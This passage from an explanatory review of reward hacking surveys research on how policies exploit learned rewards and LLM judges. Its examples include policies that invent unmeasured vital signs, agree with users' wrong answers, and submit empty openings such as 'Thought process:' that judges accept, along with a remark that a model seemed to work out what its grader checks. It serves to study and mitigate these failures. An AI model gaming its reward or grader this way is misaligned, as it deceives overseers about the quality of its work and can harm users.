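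The independence condition carries much of the weight. Kwa and colleagues describe a true reward that is standard normal and an error that has a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all outputs with extreme scores come from the noisy middle, so the true reward stops growing. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, but their point stands.)

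To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on ordinary chat outputs looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The rewards therefore seem light-tailed, so their errors are probably light-tailed too.

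The theorem also proves only that harmful policies exist. Training may not find them, because it can't reinforce an output that never comes up. A reward with an upper limit, such as passing or failing a test, can't be heavy-tailed, and the copying in CodeWorld earned that kind of reward. So heavy tails can lead to reward hacking, but they probably aren't its usual cause.

### Low error on the data, high regret

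A designer normally judges a learned reward by its error on held-out data. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a theorem about when a small error is good enough. They measure regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the cost of moving away from the starting policy. Their bound is

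regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × error variance.

Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the KL penalty is weak. The error variance is the variance of the learned reward's error on the labelled data. Coverage is the largest ratio of how often a trained policy produces an output to how often that output appears in the labelled data. This maximum is taken over the policies trained on the learned reward, on the true reward and on every blend of the two.

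The theorem assumes that the labelled data give some probability to everything the starting policy can produce, and that training finds the exact optimum of reward minus penalty.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts. The true reward is −1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, but the learned reward gives the bad answer +1. Before training, the variance of the learned reward's error on the model's outputs is only 0.004. With β = 10, training on the learned reward raises the share of bad answers to 95.7%. The regret is 1.6, of which 0.96 is lost true reward and the rest is the penalty for moving so far from the original model.

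Since coverage can't exceed 1,000 in this example, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 if the error variance is below 0.00002. A small enough error therefore ensures a good policy, but the required size depends on the probability of the rarest output, so no fixed threshold is safe in every case. If the bad answer came up once in a million attempts, the variance would be 0.000004, which is below the threshold, but training at β = 20 would still make that answer 99.8% of outputs.

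More labels of the usual kind are an inefficient remedy, because random samples rarely include the bad answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from what they call the envelope. For each output, they take the highest probability that training could give it under any plausible reward, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This makes rare outputs that the current judge might be overrating appear much more often.

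The researchers tested this on trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After they corrected the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical outputs, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labels on envelope samples instead, it fell to 2.1%.

A second experiment used summaries of medical consultations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so some policies invented vital signs that nobody had measured. An AI model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes were typical, training raised the share of summaries with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%, and the judge's completeness score still improved. Another AI model supplied the reference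 ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would have rated the summaries.

The envelope requires the true reward to be fairly close to the current judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that designers typically can't verify this.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that errors on improbable outputs are harmless. The difference is how long training lasts. They study gradual training, in which rare outputs have little influence on each update. If a learned reward is wrong only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, the policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced, up to some chosen time. But this probability threshold shrinks exponentially as that time increases, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run may do a great deal of harm in a longer one.

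Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in the learned reward help. A policy can get stuck on a common, mediocre answer when a better one is rare, and a reward that underrates the mediocre answer prevents this. The researchers built versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than the ordinary version did, though sometimes still weakly.

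### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

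With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

- d(α − βd) for the best of n answers;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the optimisation pressure above. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives a maximum true reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The true reward falls back to zero at d = 5, which corresponds to about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

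Larger proxies and more data made the decline smaller. A larger policy did not make it worse, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Independent noise alone would not have caused a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. They give the example of a proxy that learns to favour long answers because length correlated with quality in the data.

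*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. In that work, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the objective didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because length was only one of the features involved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with automatically checked tasks in which a language model's reward from the checker rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

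Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to the picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the KL budget and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Beyond a certain point, a larger KL budget helps only if the designer also collects more comparisons. The limit rises very slowly with data. If p is 1, it is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

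They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the growth is clearly slow, but the evidence for the square root is weak.

This success supports the random model, since the theory treats answers as independent draws and optimisation as selection among them. However, it concerns only the height of the peak. The bound allows the true reward to level off after the peak, so it doesn't explain why the true reward falls.

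A fall isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of selection among several answers that found four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For instance, a proxy that gives every answer exactly 5 points too many still ranks the answers correctly, so selection does no harm.

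### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models now often judge answers during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge had to decide whether each answer matched a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, using phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

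Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty answers to a range of judges. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted three of the answers on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A blank space | A colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
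| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These models are no longer current, and the best of them made few mistakes on this set. But a single phrase fooled several judges on thousands of questions, and translations of "Solution" worked in several languages. A policy could therefore reuse one trick, whereas it would have to find a new one for each question if a judge's errors were independent from one question to the next. The phrases are typical openings of worked solutions, so the judges may have learned to associate them with correct answers, though that would not explain why a blank space also worked.

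The repair supports the same reading. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained new judges on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten empty answers was among the fragments, but the new judges almost never accepted them on most question sets, and accepted them at most about 5% of the time on the hardest one. The new judges still agreed well with human graders. If the original errors had been independent, correcting them on the fragments would not have taught the judges to reject an empty answer such as a colon.

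Better judges help only with errors that come from judging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes in applying a rubric, a written list of criteria, from gaps in the rubric. Stronger judges substantially reduced the exploitation of mistakes in applying the rubric without eliminating it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, strong judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

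### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If a learned reward's errors are random, a designer can reduce them by averaging several learned rewards. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for estimating uncertainty in reward models, such ensembles are the most common method. In the simplest version, developers train the same model several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement among the resulting models as a sign of uncertainty.

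With 1,000 equally good options, as before, a single judge with standard normal errors overrates the winner by 3.2, and the average of 16 judges with independent errors overrates it by 0.8. But if the judges share half of their error variance, their average still overrates the winner by 2.4, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 2.3.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, especially when their judges already differ before reward-model training begins. But disagreement does not reveal an error that all the judges share. In the example of answer length, three judges trained on slightly different ratings might score a ten-paragraph answer at 61, 63 and 65, so they would disagree by about 2 even though their shared error is about 63.

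The same limit applies to methods that discount uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or simulated human annotators give inconsistent ratings. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. The method assumes the expected error is never larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. That holds if errors come from missing or noisy data, but fails when the ensemble and the annotators are all confidently wrong about the same thing.

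There is still a good reason to be cautious about uncertain scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which maximizes the learned reward, with a pessimistic one, which first lowers the scores of options with little supporting data. The paper's regret bound for the greedy policy depends on how well the data cover every option that might rank first, while the bound for the pessimistic policy depends only on how well they cover the best option. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 10 under the reference policy and a wrong answer that might rank first has 1 in 10,000, the coverage factor is 10 for the pessimistic policy and up to 10,000 for the greedy one. Pessimism can therefore require much less data, though the paper notes that it is harder to implement.

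### Which model the evidence favours

The adversarial model fits worst when used as a forecast. It predicts harm as soon as a policy leaves the data, but in Gao's and Aouad's experiments the true reward rose at first, often well above that of any of the starting policy's typical outputs. A designer who believed the forecast would have given up those gains.

The random model explains the early part of the curve better, including why scores rise faster than true reward. It also explains why extra data helps slowly. It explains the decline poorly unless errors are heavy-tailed or larger in unfamiliar situations, and it explains the regularity of the hacks even less well. Long answers, invented vital signs and empty openings each worked across many prompts, and each had an understandable connection to what the judge had learned or been told to reward.

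This regularity favours the structured model for the part of the curve where hacking happens. However, selection partly biases the evidence, because researchers notice and name hacks that have a pattern, and unrelated errors would be harder to publish. In a fairer test, researchers would plant the pattern first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases to study how each one triggers hacking during training.

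If the structured model is right, a designer can look for hacks before they spread. They can list the features that correlated with approval in the data, push each one far beyond its usual range, and ask people to rate the results. In the answer-length example, one honest rating of a ten-paragraph answer would expose an error that no number of extra ratings of short answers would reveal. Envelope sampling automates part of this search, because the outputs the judge scores highest show which features raise its scores.

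The forecast could become less reliable as policies improve. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that their curves might not hold for models that could. A policy that works out what its grader checks, as the late o3 model seemed to, can test many features and combine those that raise its score. The errors would still come from the grader and still be structured, but the policy would find the most exploitable ones much sooner than blind selection does.
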